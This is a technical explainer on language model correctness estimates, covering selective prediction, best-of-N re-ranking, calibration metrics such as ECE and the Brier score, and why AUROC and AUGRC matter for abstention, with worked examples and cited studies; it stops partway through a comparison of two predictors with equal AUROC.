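# Selective prediction and re-ranking with language model correctness estimates, and why AUROC matters for them

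## What is a correctness estimate, and what is it used for?

A correctness estimate is a number assigned to a language model's answer to a question, and it should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. People want these estimates because the wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed readers the explanations that three language models gave for their answers. The readers tended to overestimate how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

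A correctness predictor is whatever produces the score. It may be the answering model itself, a separately trained model, a statistic over several answers, or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states (the internal vectors it computes while processing text) as input. Researchers also have to decide which answers count as correct. *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) counts an answer as correct only if its text exactly matches a reference answer. Steyvers and colleagues had a language model judge whether the answer and the reference meant the same thing. People also graded the answers to 336 of the trivia questions, and their grades agreed with the model's 97% of the time.

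Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A correctness predictor gives each answer one of three scores. Real scores usually take many more values, but using three keeps the arithmetic short.

| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| 0.50 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |

### Withholding an answer, or choosing among several

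In selective prediction, the model writes one answer per question. The predictor scores the answer, and the system shows it to the user if the score reaches a threshold that the operator set in advance. Otherwise the system abstains, which can mean printing "I don't know" or passing the question to a person or a stronger model.

With a threshold of 0.9, the system in the table answers 40 of the 100 questions and gets 4 of those wrong. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 40%. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises coverage to 80% and selective risk to 22.5% (18 wrong out of 80). With no threshold, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

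In symbols, let *f* be the model and let *g(x)* be 1 when the system answers question *x* and 0 when it abstains. Let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

where *y* is the reference answer and *E* the average over questions.

At the threshold of 0.9, the system withholds 26 wrong answers, but also 34 right ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of medicine, where missing a diagnosis is far worse than asking a human expert. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold. An operator can cap the selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest selective risk.

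Re-ranking, also known as best-of-N, generates N answers to the same question, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. The answers can differ because a language model picks each next piece of text at random according to its own probabilities. For example, a model asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened might answer 1928, 1930, 1932 and 1934, with scores of 0.35, 0.64, 0.71 and 0.20. The system would return 1932, which is correct.

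Re-ranking does not use a threshold. The system only compares candidates with each other, so subtracting 0.2 from all four scores would not change which one it picks. It also answers every question, so any benefit has to appear as higher accuracy at full coverage. An operator can combine re-ranking with selective prediction by picking the highest-scoring candidate and then abstaining if its score is too low.

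### Measuring how good a score is

A score is calibrated when stated probability and frequency agree: of the answers scored 0.8, 80% are right. The predictor in the table falls short of this. Its 0.95 answers are right 90% of the time, a gap of 5 points, and the other two groups are each off by 10 points, always on the side of overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size:

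$$0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.08$$

When scores take many values, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar scores, such as ten bins of equal width, then compares the average score in each bin with the share of its answers that are right.

AUROC measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three wrong answers score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, there are nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer to compare.

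In a small example, three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three wrong answers have scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Each right answer is compared with each wrong one, and earns 1 point if its score is higher and half a point if the scores tie. The right answers at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all three wrong ones, so they earn 3 points each. The right answer at 0.6 scores lower than 0.7, ties with 0.6 and scores higher than 0.3, so it earns 1.5 points. The total is 7.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.83. Halving all six scores would alter the calibration a good deal but not the AUROC, because all nine comparisons would come out the same. Steyvers and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is the property AUROC measures.

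An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The 100 answers in the first table form 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answers' points from these pairs total 1,550, so the AUROC is 1,550 / 2,100, or about 0.74.

The abbreviation stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name left over from wartime radar work. The ROC curve plots two rates against each other as the threshold falls. "Positive" here means a right answer. The true-positive rate is therefore the share of all right answers that pass the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of all wrong answers that pass it. For the six answers above:

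| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

With the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, the curve climbs straight up to 2/3, runs level to a false-positive rate of 1/3, slants up to the top and then runs level again. The slant comes from the tie, where one right and one wrong answer pass the threshold together. The three strips under the curve have areas of 4/18, 5/18 and 6/18, totaling 15/18, or 0.83 again. The two results always match. Hanley and McNeil explained this equivalence in 1982 in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* for medical tests, where the area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one.

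The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with selective risk because both have the same numerator, the number of wrong answers given. In the 100-question example, 4 of the 40 answers given at a threshold of 0.9 are wrong. The false-positive rate is 4 out of all 30 wrong answers, or 13%, while selective risk is 4 out of the 40 answers given, or 10%.

AUROC also depends on which answers are paired. Pooled AUROC combines answers to many questions, so most of its pairs compare answers to different questions. Within-question AUROC only pairs right and wrong answers to the same question. Published figures are often pooled, but re-ranking only compares answers to the same question.

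### Where the scores come from

The score that takes the least compute is the sequence probability. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, and the sequence probability is the product of these over the whole answer. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a sequence probability of about 0.68. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to one.

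Stated confidence, or verbal confidence, is the model's written answer when asked how sure it is, such as "80%". It doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, so it is convenient for commercial systems that hide them. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated confidence was less accurate than confidence read directly from the probabilities.

To compute P(True), the model first answers the question. A second prompt then gives it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true" (or "yes") rather than "false". Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method in 2022, along with P(IK) (short for "I know"), which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly.

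Sample agreement compares several answers to the same question. If seven out of ten sampled answers are 1932, that answer scores 0.7. Self-consistency is the practice of returning the most frequent answer, and the same samples also provide its agreement score. A variant, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. These scores are still in use. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used token probability, self-consistency and semantic entropy as baselines for a model they trained to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger system.

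### From character recognition to question answering

The option to abstain is much older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) designed a system for reading printed characters that could reject a character instead of identifying it, and sought the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the optimum rule, which is to reject a pattern when the probability of its most likely class is below a fixed threshold. Chow assumed that the probabilities were fully known. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied what a learner can achieve from a finite sample of examples, in terms of a trade-off between risk and coverage. In their strictest case the learner may never err, so it answers only where every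 rule that fits its training data gives the same label. This still leaves useful coverage when there are finitely many candidate rules, but there is no general guarantee when there are infinitely many, and for some data distributions a linear classifier would have to reject everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) then applied the approach to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*.

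Geifman and El-Yaniv's method takes a trained image classifier and any confidence score, and searches for a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a chosen target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network misclassified about 6.5% of images. With a target risk of 1%, it classified 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. They noted that the score need not be a true probability for this purpose, as long as it ranks the images coherently.

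They also compared two scores on the same ImageNet classifier. The first was the largest class probability. The second measured how much the output varied when the network was run many times with random parts switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. Because the classifier was the same, the whole difference came from how the two scores ranked the images.

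In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested a single correctness predictor for both selection and re-ranking. Their question-answering system retrieved 100 passages for each question and extracted a short span as the answer. It answered 41.0% of a test set of real search queries correctly. They trained a classifier to predict whether each answer was correct, using the system's scores and an averaged hidden-state vector for the question and passage. For selection, they measured the share of questions the system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right. This share was 28.9% with a predictor that used only the system's scores, rescaled across the candidates, and 30.5% with the classifier. For re-ranking, the classifier chose among 1,000 candidate spans per question. This raised accuracy from 41.0% to 41.4%, and the share of questions with a right answer among the top five from 57.8% to 59.0%.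 The gains are small, and the models were small even for 2021. The candidates were also spans from retrieved text, whereas re-ranking today mostly works on sampled answers.

In the same experiments, a predictor based on the system's raw, unnormalised scores reached an AUROC of 0.65 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones across questions, which is weak but well above chance. Using it to choose among the candidate spans reduced accuracy from 41.0% to 10.3%.

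The other result concerns a second question-answering system, which wrote its answers instead of extracting them. Its best predictor had an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.79 for the extractive system, and yet it could answer only 11.3% of questions at 80% accuracy, against 30.5%. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. The second system was right on only 25.5% of questions, so even a perfect score could not have let it answer more than about 32% of them at that accuracy. (The paper describes its AUROC as the area under a plot of risk against coverage, which is a different quantity. Within each system, though, the reported values rise as selection improves, as the usual AUROC would and an area under a risk curve would not.)

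So a correctness estimate with a respectable AUROC can ruin the results of re-ranking, and a system with a higher AUROC may have to abstain more than one with a lower AUROC. How well does AUROC predict the errors that abstention will remove and the better answers that re-ranking will find, and what else do we need to know?

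## Why can a well-calibrated score fail to separate right answers from wrong ones?

If a model gets 70% of its questions right and a correctness predictor gives every answer a score of 0.7, the score matches the accuracy, so the ECE is 0. But every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. In selective prediction, any threshold up to 0.7 shows every answer, and any higher threshold shows none. In re-ranking, all the candidates tie, so the system has to pick one at random.

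Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give an example of the opposite kind. Their imaginary predictor scores every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.85 lets through all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Its calibration is terrible, though. The answers at 0.9 are always right, a gap of 0.1, and the answers at 0.8 are never right, a gap of 0.8. If the model is again right 70% of the time, the ECE is

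$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.31$$

The predictor with the very poor ECE is therefore ideal for abstaining and re-ranking, while the constant score is useless for both despite its perfect ECE. Recent papers on language models warn about the constant score, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both give it as a reason to report AUROC alongside ECE.

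### What the Brier score adds

Many evaluations also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A decomposition named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy splits it into three parts. Put all answers with the same score *s<sub>k</sub>* into group *k*. Let *w<sub>k</sub>* be the group's share of all answers, *a<sub>k</sub>* the share of the group that is right, and *a* the model's overall accuracy. Then

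$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (s_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability squares the same gaps that ECE uses. Despite the name, lower values are better, and a calibrated score has a reliability of 0. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so no predictor can change it.

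For the 0.9/0.8 score, reliability is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.199, and resolution is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the maximum for a model with 70% accuracy. The constant score has only one group, whose accuracy equals the overall accuracy, so both terms are 0. The last row of the table shows the three-score predictor from the earlier 100-question example.

| Predictor | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
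|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong | 0.199 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.199 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 0.95, 0.75 or 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.21 | 0.182 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

The useless score and the perfect sorter have almost the same Brier score, because the sorter's large reliability error nearly cancels its large resolution. The three-score predictor has a better Brier score than both, even though it sorts far worse than the 0.9/0.8 score. Using the Brier score to choose a predictor for abstention would therefore lead to the wrong choice in this example.

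Resolution alone is closer to what matters for abstention, but it doesn't measure whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A predictor that scored wrong answers 0.9 and right ones 0.8 would also have a resolution of 0.21, but its AUROC would be 0.

Real scores with similar calibration can also differ in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, sample agreement and a signal read from inside the model. The researchers preregistered a prediction that sample agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst, but it failed. The ECEs were 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for sample agreement and 0.037 for the internal signal, and the confidence interval for the difference between best and worst included zero. Yet sample agreement had more than twice the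 resolution of stated confidence. The comparison is imperfect because the pooled figures cover a different set of questions for each signal, but someone looking only at the ECEs would have concluded that the three signals were interchangeable.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration fits a map from raw scores to observed frequencies, using answers already marked right or wrong. For the 0.9/0.8 score, the map sends 0.9 to 1 and 0.8 to 0. ECE and the Brier score both drop to 0, and AUROC stays at 1. For the constant score, any map sends every 0.7 to the same number, so all the answers remain tied.

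The asymmetry is general. Let *m* be a strictly increasing map. For any two answers with scores *s* and *t*,

$$m(s) > m(t) \iff s > t$$

and ties stay ties. AUROC only counts the outcomes of such comparisons, so it can't change. Neither can the behavior of the system. A threshold of *m(t)* on the new scores admits exactly the answers that a threshold of *t* admitted on the old ones, and the candidate with the highest score keeps its place. Recalibration can therefore give a good ranking honest numbers, but it can't give honest numbers a good ranking.

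This only holds if the same map applies to every answer. An operator who fits separate maps for legal and medical questions can change how legal answers rank against medical ones, and so can change pooled AUROC.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a strength that AUROC ignores the scale of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, since stated confidence, which is often on the wrong scale, and sample agreement, which moves in coarse steps, may both still rank answers sensibly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts the same property against AUROC, because a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount without lowering its AUROC. This objection is fair when someone acts on the number itself, as a doctor might on "90% likely", but an operator who tunes a threshold on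 labelled data doesn't need the number to be calibrated.

Only some of the usual recalibration methods are strictly increasing. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, is strictly increasing as long as the fitted slope is positive. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases but can be flat in places. Where a higher score had lower accuracy in the labelled data than the score below it, the method gives both the same value, which creates ties.

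In the six-answer example from the previous section, the right answers scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the wrong ones scored 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Half the answers at 0.6 were right but the one at 0.7 was wrong, so accuracy falls as the score rises, and isotonic regression gives all three answers the value 1/3. It maps 0.3 to 0 and both of the top scores to 1. The right answer at 0.6 used to rank below the wrong one at 0.7 and now ties with it, which raises AUROC from 7.5/9 to 8/9. Such merging never lowers AUROC on the answers used for fitting, but it can on new answers, because it also hides real differences. The operator also can no longer set a threshold that separates the answers at 0.6 from the one at 0.7.

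Temperature scaling is a subtler case. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw number, or logit, for each option. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant *T* and then converts them to probabilities as usual. A *T* above 1 softens the probabilities. With two options the order of the answers never changes, but with three or more it can. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three options:

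| Logits | Top probability at *T* = 1 | Top probability at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

In the top row, the leading option is clearly ahead of two equally likely alternatives. In the bottom row, it is almost level with one alternative and far ahead of the other. Softening the probabilities raises both alternatives in the top row but mainly the less likely one in the bottom row, so the two rows swap order. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare and to have little effect on abstention.

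### How much of the shortfall is a ranking problem?

Rabanser and Papernot studied why systems that abstain fall short of a perfect ordering, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy is *a*, a perfect ordering gets every accepted answer right up to a coverage of *a*, and a share *a/c* right at any higher coverage *c*. They define the selective classification gap as this ideal share minus the actual share. For the three-score predictor, the gap is 100% − 90% = 10 percentage points at 40% coverage, and 87.5% − 77.5% = 10 points at 80% coverage.

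They then prove an upper bound on the gap, which is the sum of five terms:

- The Bayes term covers errors that even the best possible classifier would make, because the input doesn't settle the answer.
- The approximation term covers the distance between the model and that best classifier on the questions the system accepts.
- The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong questions.
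- The statistical term comes from testing on a finite number of examples, and shrinks with the square root of that number.
- The miscellaneous term covers imperfect training and any difference between the training data and the data in use.

Since this is a bound, the terms needn't add up to the gap, and nobody should read them as percentages of it.

The ranking term has an exact definition. Let η(*x*) be the true probability that the model's answer to question *x* is right. Let *A<sub>c</sub>* be the questions the system accepts at coverage *c*, and *A\*<sub>c</sub>* the equally large set of questions with the highest η. Then

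$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = E[\eta(x) \mid x \in A^*_c] - E[\eta(x) \mid x \in A_c]$$

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 50% chance on the other half, which again makes 70% overall. At 50% coverage, the best choice is to accept the easy half, which gives 90% accuracy. A system with a constant score has to accept half of the questions at random, so its accuracy is 70% and its ranking term is 20 points. Its whole gap is 30 points, since a perfect ordering would make no errors at this coverage. The other 10 points would remain even if the system accepted exactly the easy half.

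Applying a strictly increasing map to the score doesn't change *A<sub>c</sub>*, and *A\*<sub>c</sub>* doesn't depend on the score, so the ranking term stays the same. Shrinking that term requires information the old score lacked, such as the model's hidden states or disagreement among several models.

In their experiments, Rabanser and Papernot trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared four ways of getting a score. One was the largest class probability, and another was the same probability after temperature scaling. The remaining two changed the training. Self-adaptive training corrects doubtful training labels as it goes along, and an ensemble averages five separately trained networks. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives these figures, where the gap is the average over all coverages:

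| Score | Small network: gap | ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

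On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but barely changed the gap. Self-adaptive training had an ECE more than ten times that of temperature scaling, yet its gap was smaller. The ensemble had the smallest gap on all three networks. Some of its advantage may come from better classification rather than better ranking, because averaging five networks also changes which answers are right. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms are harder to separate when a training method alters accuracy.

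A method that can reorder answers may also make their ranking worse. Rabanser's thesis lists vector and Dirichlet scaling, which adjust the classes separately, among the ways to close the gap. In their paper, Rabanser and Papernot advise against both, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which these methods lowered AUROC. They also advise against histogram binning, which gives every answer in a bin the same score, so the system has to choose among them at random.

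Rabanser and Papernot also briefly tested two language models, the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the average gap was 0.107 for the smaller model and 0.082 for the larger one. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, so most of the gap came from questions where people and models disagreed about the answer. Temperature scaling again lowered ECE without closing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both. They describe these results as preliminary, and both models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

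### The ideal score is calibrated as well

Calibration and ranking do not conflict. A score equal to the true probability that each answer is right, given the information available to the predictor, is calibrated by definition and ranks answers as well as that information allows. Take two answers with probabilities *p* and *q* of being right, where *p* is larger, and suppose that the outcomes are independent. The chance that only the first is right is *p*(1 − *q*), and the chance that only the second is right is *q*(1 − *p*). The difference is *p* − *q*, which is positive, so when only one of the two answers is right, it is more likely to be the one ranked higher.

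In the example with easy and hard halves, the ideal score is 0.9 for easy questions and 0.5 for hard ones. Its ECE is 0, its Brier score is 0.17 and its AUROC is 0.74. No predictor whose only input is which half a question belongs to can do better. An AUROC well below 1 can therefore result from missing information rather than poor use of the information available.

The constant 0.7 is calibrated on the same questions, and so are many scores in between. If we group the questions by any feature, such as length or first letter, and give each answer the accuracy of its group, the resulting scores are calibrated even if the feature is unrelated to correctness. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so predictors other than the true probability can reach its minimum. The Brier score is proper, so no predictor does better on average than the true probability.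 That makes it a safe training target, but when two scores are both flawed, it can still favor the one that is worse for abstention, as the table of three predictors showed.

Multicalibration is a stricter kind of calibration that is linked to how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It requires the scores to match the frequencies within many subgroups as well as overall. The constant 0.7 fails when the two halves are checked separately, because it is 20 points too low on the easy half and 20 points too high on the hard one. Rabanser and Papernot build on a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues to connect multicalibration to a practical test. If another predictor can forecast the model's errors better than the model's own confidence does, the model is miscalibrated on some subgroup, and its ranking may have room to improve.

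They tried this on image classifiers by training a small network on each classifier's internal features to predict its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the easiest of their three datasets, the small network improved little on the classifier's own confidence as training went on. On CIFAR-100, it did much better than the plain and temperature-scaled probabilities, but little better than self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On photographs of car models, it improved little on the ensemble but more on the other methods.

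### Calibration and ranking across language models

Plaut and colleagues tested how calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones vary across language models. They gave 14 chat models questions from five multiple-choice datasets, using two prompt wordings, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so the results are dated, but few studies have compared so many models in the same way.

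Most of the models were overconfident, and more accurate models were not clearly better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, p = 0.47). But AUROC rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83. Falcon 7B answered 29.1% of the questions correctly and had an average AUROC of 0.518, barely above chance. GPT-4 Turbo answered 86.6% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.855.

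The trend has exceptions. Mixtral 8x7B was right 69.0% of the time but had an AUROC of only 0.616, while Llama 3 8B was right 58.6% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.712. AUROC also varied by dataset. On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the average AUROC was 0.579, although the models answered it about as accurately as the other datasets.

Plaut and colleagues infer that, under current training methods, correctness prediction will keep improving with capability but calibration will not. The evidence for the calibration claim is weak. With 14 models, a measured correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

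They also used the largest logit as a score. It isn't a probability, so calibration doesn't apply to it, yet for the ten most accurate models it beat chance in 78 of 80 tests. It usually ranked answers somewhat less well than the probability did. For Llama 3 70B, the logit's AUROC was 0.726, compared with 0.817 for the probability.

Miscalibration still mattered, because nobody could read a suitable threshold directly from the probabilities. Plaut and colleagues instead chose the threshold that worked best on 20 labelled questions for each model. They awarded 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2. When a wrong answer lost only 1 point, GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing (73.3 to 73.6), because abstaining seldom improved the score.

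A much newer set of models shows how ECE can mislead someone choosing between them. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) trained models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters to choose among lettered options in Chinese. The models output only a probability for each option. They were tested on a benchmark of 307,900 decisions, most of them in medicine and general knowledge. AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and E-AURC subtracts the area that a perfect ordering would have at the same accuracy. Lower is better for both.

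| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | E-AURC | Accuracy at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 83.11% | 0.27% | 3.40% | 1.89% | 92.53% |
| 2 billion | 84.11% | 0.64% | 3.08% | 1.75% | 93.24% |
| 4 billion | 85.97% | 1.00% | 2.52% | 1.48% | 94.72% |

An operator choosing by ECE would pick the smallest model, which is the worst of the three at abstaining. The larger models are also more accurate, which alone lowers AURC, but E-AURC falls too, so higher accuracy doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. However, all three ECEs are tiny, and each model comes from a single training run. Calibration also doesn't always worsen with size. Yan and Guo trained three other models of the same sizes that can extract names and other items from text, and their ECE fell with size, from 0.43% to 0.26% to 0.14%.

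The smallest model's very low ECE results partly from pooling subjects. Before temperature scaling, the model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions and about right on medical ones. Using one temperature for all subjects reduced the general overconfidence to 1.4 points but left the model underconfident by 1.1 points in medicine and 2.0 points in finance. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin that mixes subjects, so pooled ECE fell from 1.07% to 0.28% even though ECE rose from 0.17% to 1.13% in medicine and from 1.50% to 3.06% in finance. Yan and Guo recommend fitting a separate temperature for each subject when the subject is known in advance. This could also change the order in which the system declines to answer questions, because it rescales scores differently for each subject.

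## How far does AUROC determine the error rate of a system that abstains?

AUROC measures how well correctness estimates rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how common wrong answers are. But the error rate that users see depends heavily on their frequency. An operator needs the model's accuracy and the shape of the ROC curve to calculate that error rate, not just the area under the curve.

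### From the ROC curve to the risk-coverage curve

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of all questions correctly. At a given threshold, a share *t* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong answers pass. These are the true-positive and false-positive rates, so together they mark one point on the ROC curve. Out of all questions, a share *at* then gets a right answer and a share (1 − *a*)*f* gets a wrong one, so

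$$\text{coverage} = at + (1-a)f, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{(1-a)f}{at + (1-a)f}$$

For example, let *a* = 0.7, *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1. Then the system answers 42% of all questions correctly and 3% incorrectly, so coverage is 45% and selective risk is 3/45, or 6.7%. Repeating this calculation at every threshold converts the ROC curve into the risk-coverage curve.

The same ROC point leads to very different error rates when the model's accuracy changes:

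| Accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 14.3% |
| 70% | 45% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 55% | 1.8% |

It's easier to see why if we count right answers per wrong answer. Among the answers that pass the threshold, this ratio is

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

A model with 70% accuracy gives 7 right answers for every 3 wrong ones. The threshold in the example multiplies this ratio by 0.6/0.1 = 6, which gives 14 right answers for each wrong one. An operator who wants a selective risk of at most 5% needs at least 19 right answers for each wrong one, so *t* must be at least 8.1 times *f*. The thresholds that meet this condition lie on or above a steep straight line from the bottom left corner of the ROC plot. With 90% accuracy, *t* would only need to be 2.1 times *f*.

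Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that if two models have the same accuracy, the ROC curve of one lies above the other's everywhere exactly when its risk-coverage curve lies below the other's everywhere. This is because, at a fixed accuracy and coverage, accepting more right answers means accepting fewer wrong ones. In that case, the model with the higher ROC curve is better for abstaining. But ROC curves often cross, and then the model with the higher AUROC may have the higher risk at the coverage the operator needs.

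### The average that AUROC does fix

Selective risk divides the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, divide it by the number of questions asked instead, and call the result generalized risk. It equals (1 − *a*)*f*, which is 3% in the example above. AUGRC is the average of this rate over all coverages from 0 to 100%, and it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

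$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

We can derive the formula by drawing two questions at random and setting the threshold at the score of the first. Every position in the ranking is equally likely, so this amounts to picking a coverage at random. AUGRC is then the probability that the second answer is wrong and scores above the first. There are two ways for this to happen:

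- Both answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)², and the second has the higher score, which happens half the time.
- The first answer is right and the second is wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *a*), and the wrong one has the higher score, which has probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding the two gives the formula. (Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that both answers are wrong, or that one is wrong and outscores a right one. That probability is twice the AUGRC, because it counts a pair whichever answer came first.)

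For a model with 70% accuracy, the values are:

| AUROC | AUGRC | Average number of wrong answers given per 100 questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 15.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.087 | 8.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.066 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 4.5 |

Even a perfect ordering doesn't reach 0, because a system that answers more than 70% of the questions has to give some wrong answers.

At a fixed accuracy, then, a higher AUROC always means fewer wrong answers on average over all coverages. By the formula, raising AUROC by 0.1 prevents an average of 2.1 wrong answers per 100 questions if the model is right 70% of the time, but only 0.9 if it is right 90% of the time. Raising accuracy can help more than improving the ranking. With an AUROC of 0.8, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% lowers AUGRC from 0.087 to 0.052. To get the same result at 70% accuracy, AUROC would have to rise to about 0.97.

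### Two predictors with the same AUROC

An operator doesn't run a system at all coverages, though, but at one. Suppose a model gives 70 right and 30 wrong answers, and two predictors score them:

- Predictor A gives 42 of the right answers a high score. The other 28 right answers and all 30 wrong ones share a lower score.
- Predictor B gives 18 of the wrong answers a low score. The other 12 wrong answers and all 70 right ones share a higher score.

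Of the 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, each predictor orders 1,260 correctly and ties on the other 840, so each has an AUROC of (1,260 + 420) / 2,100 = 0.8. Both also have an AUGRC of 0.087.

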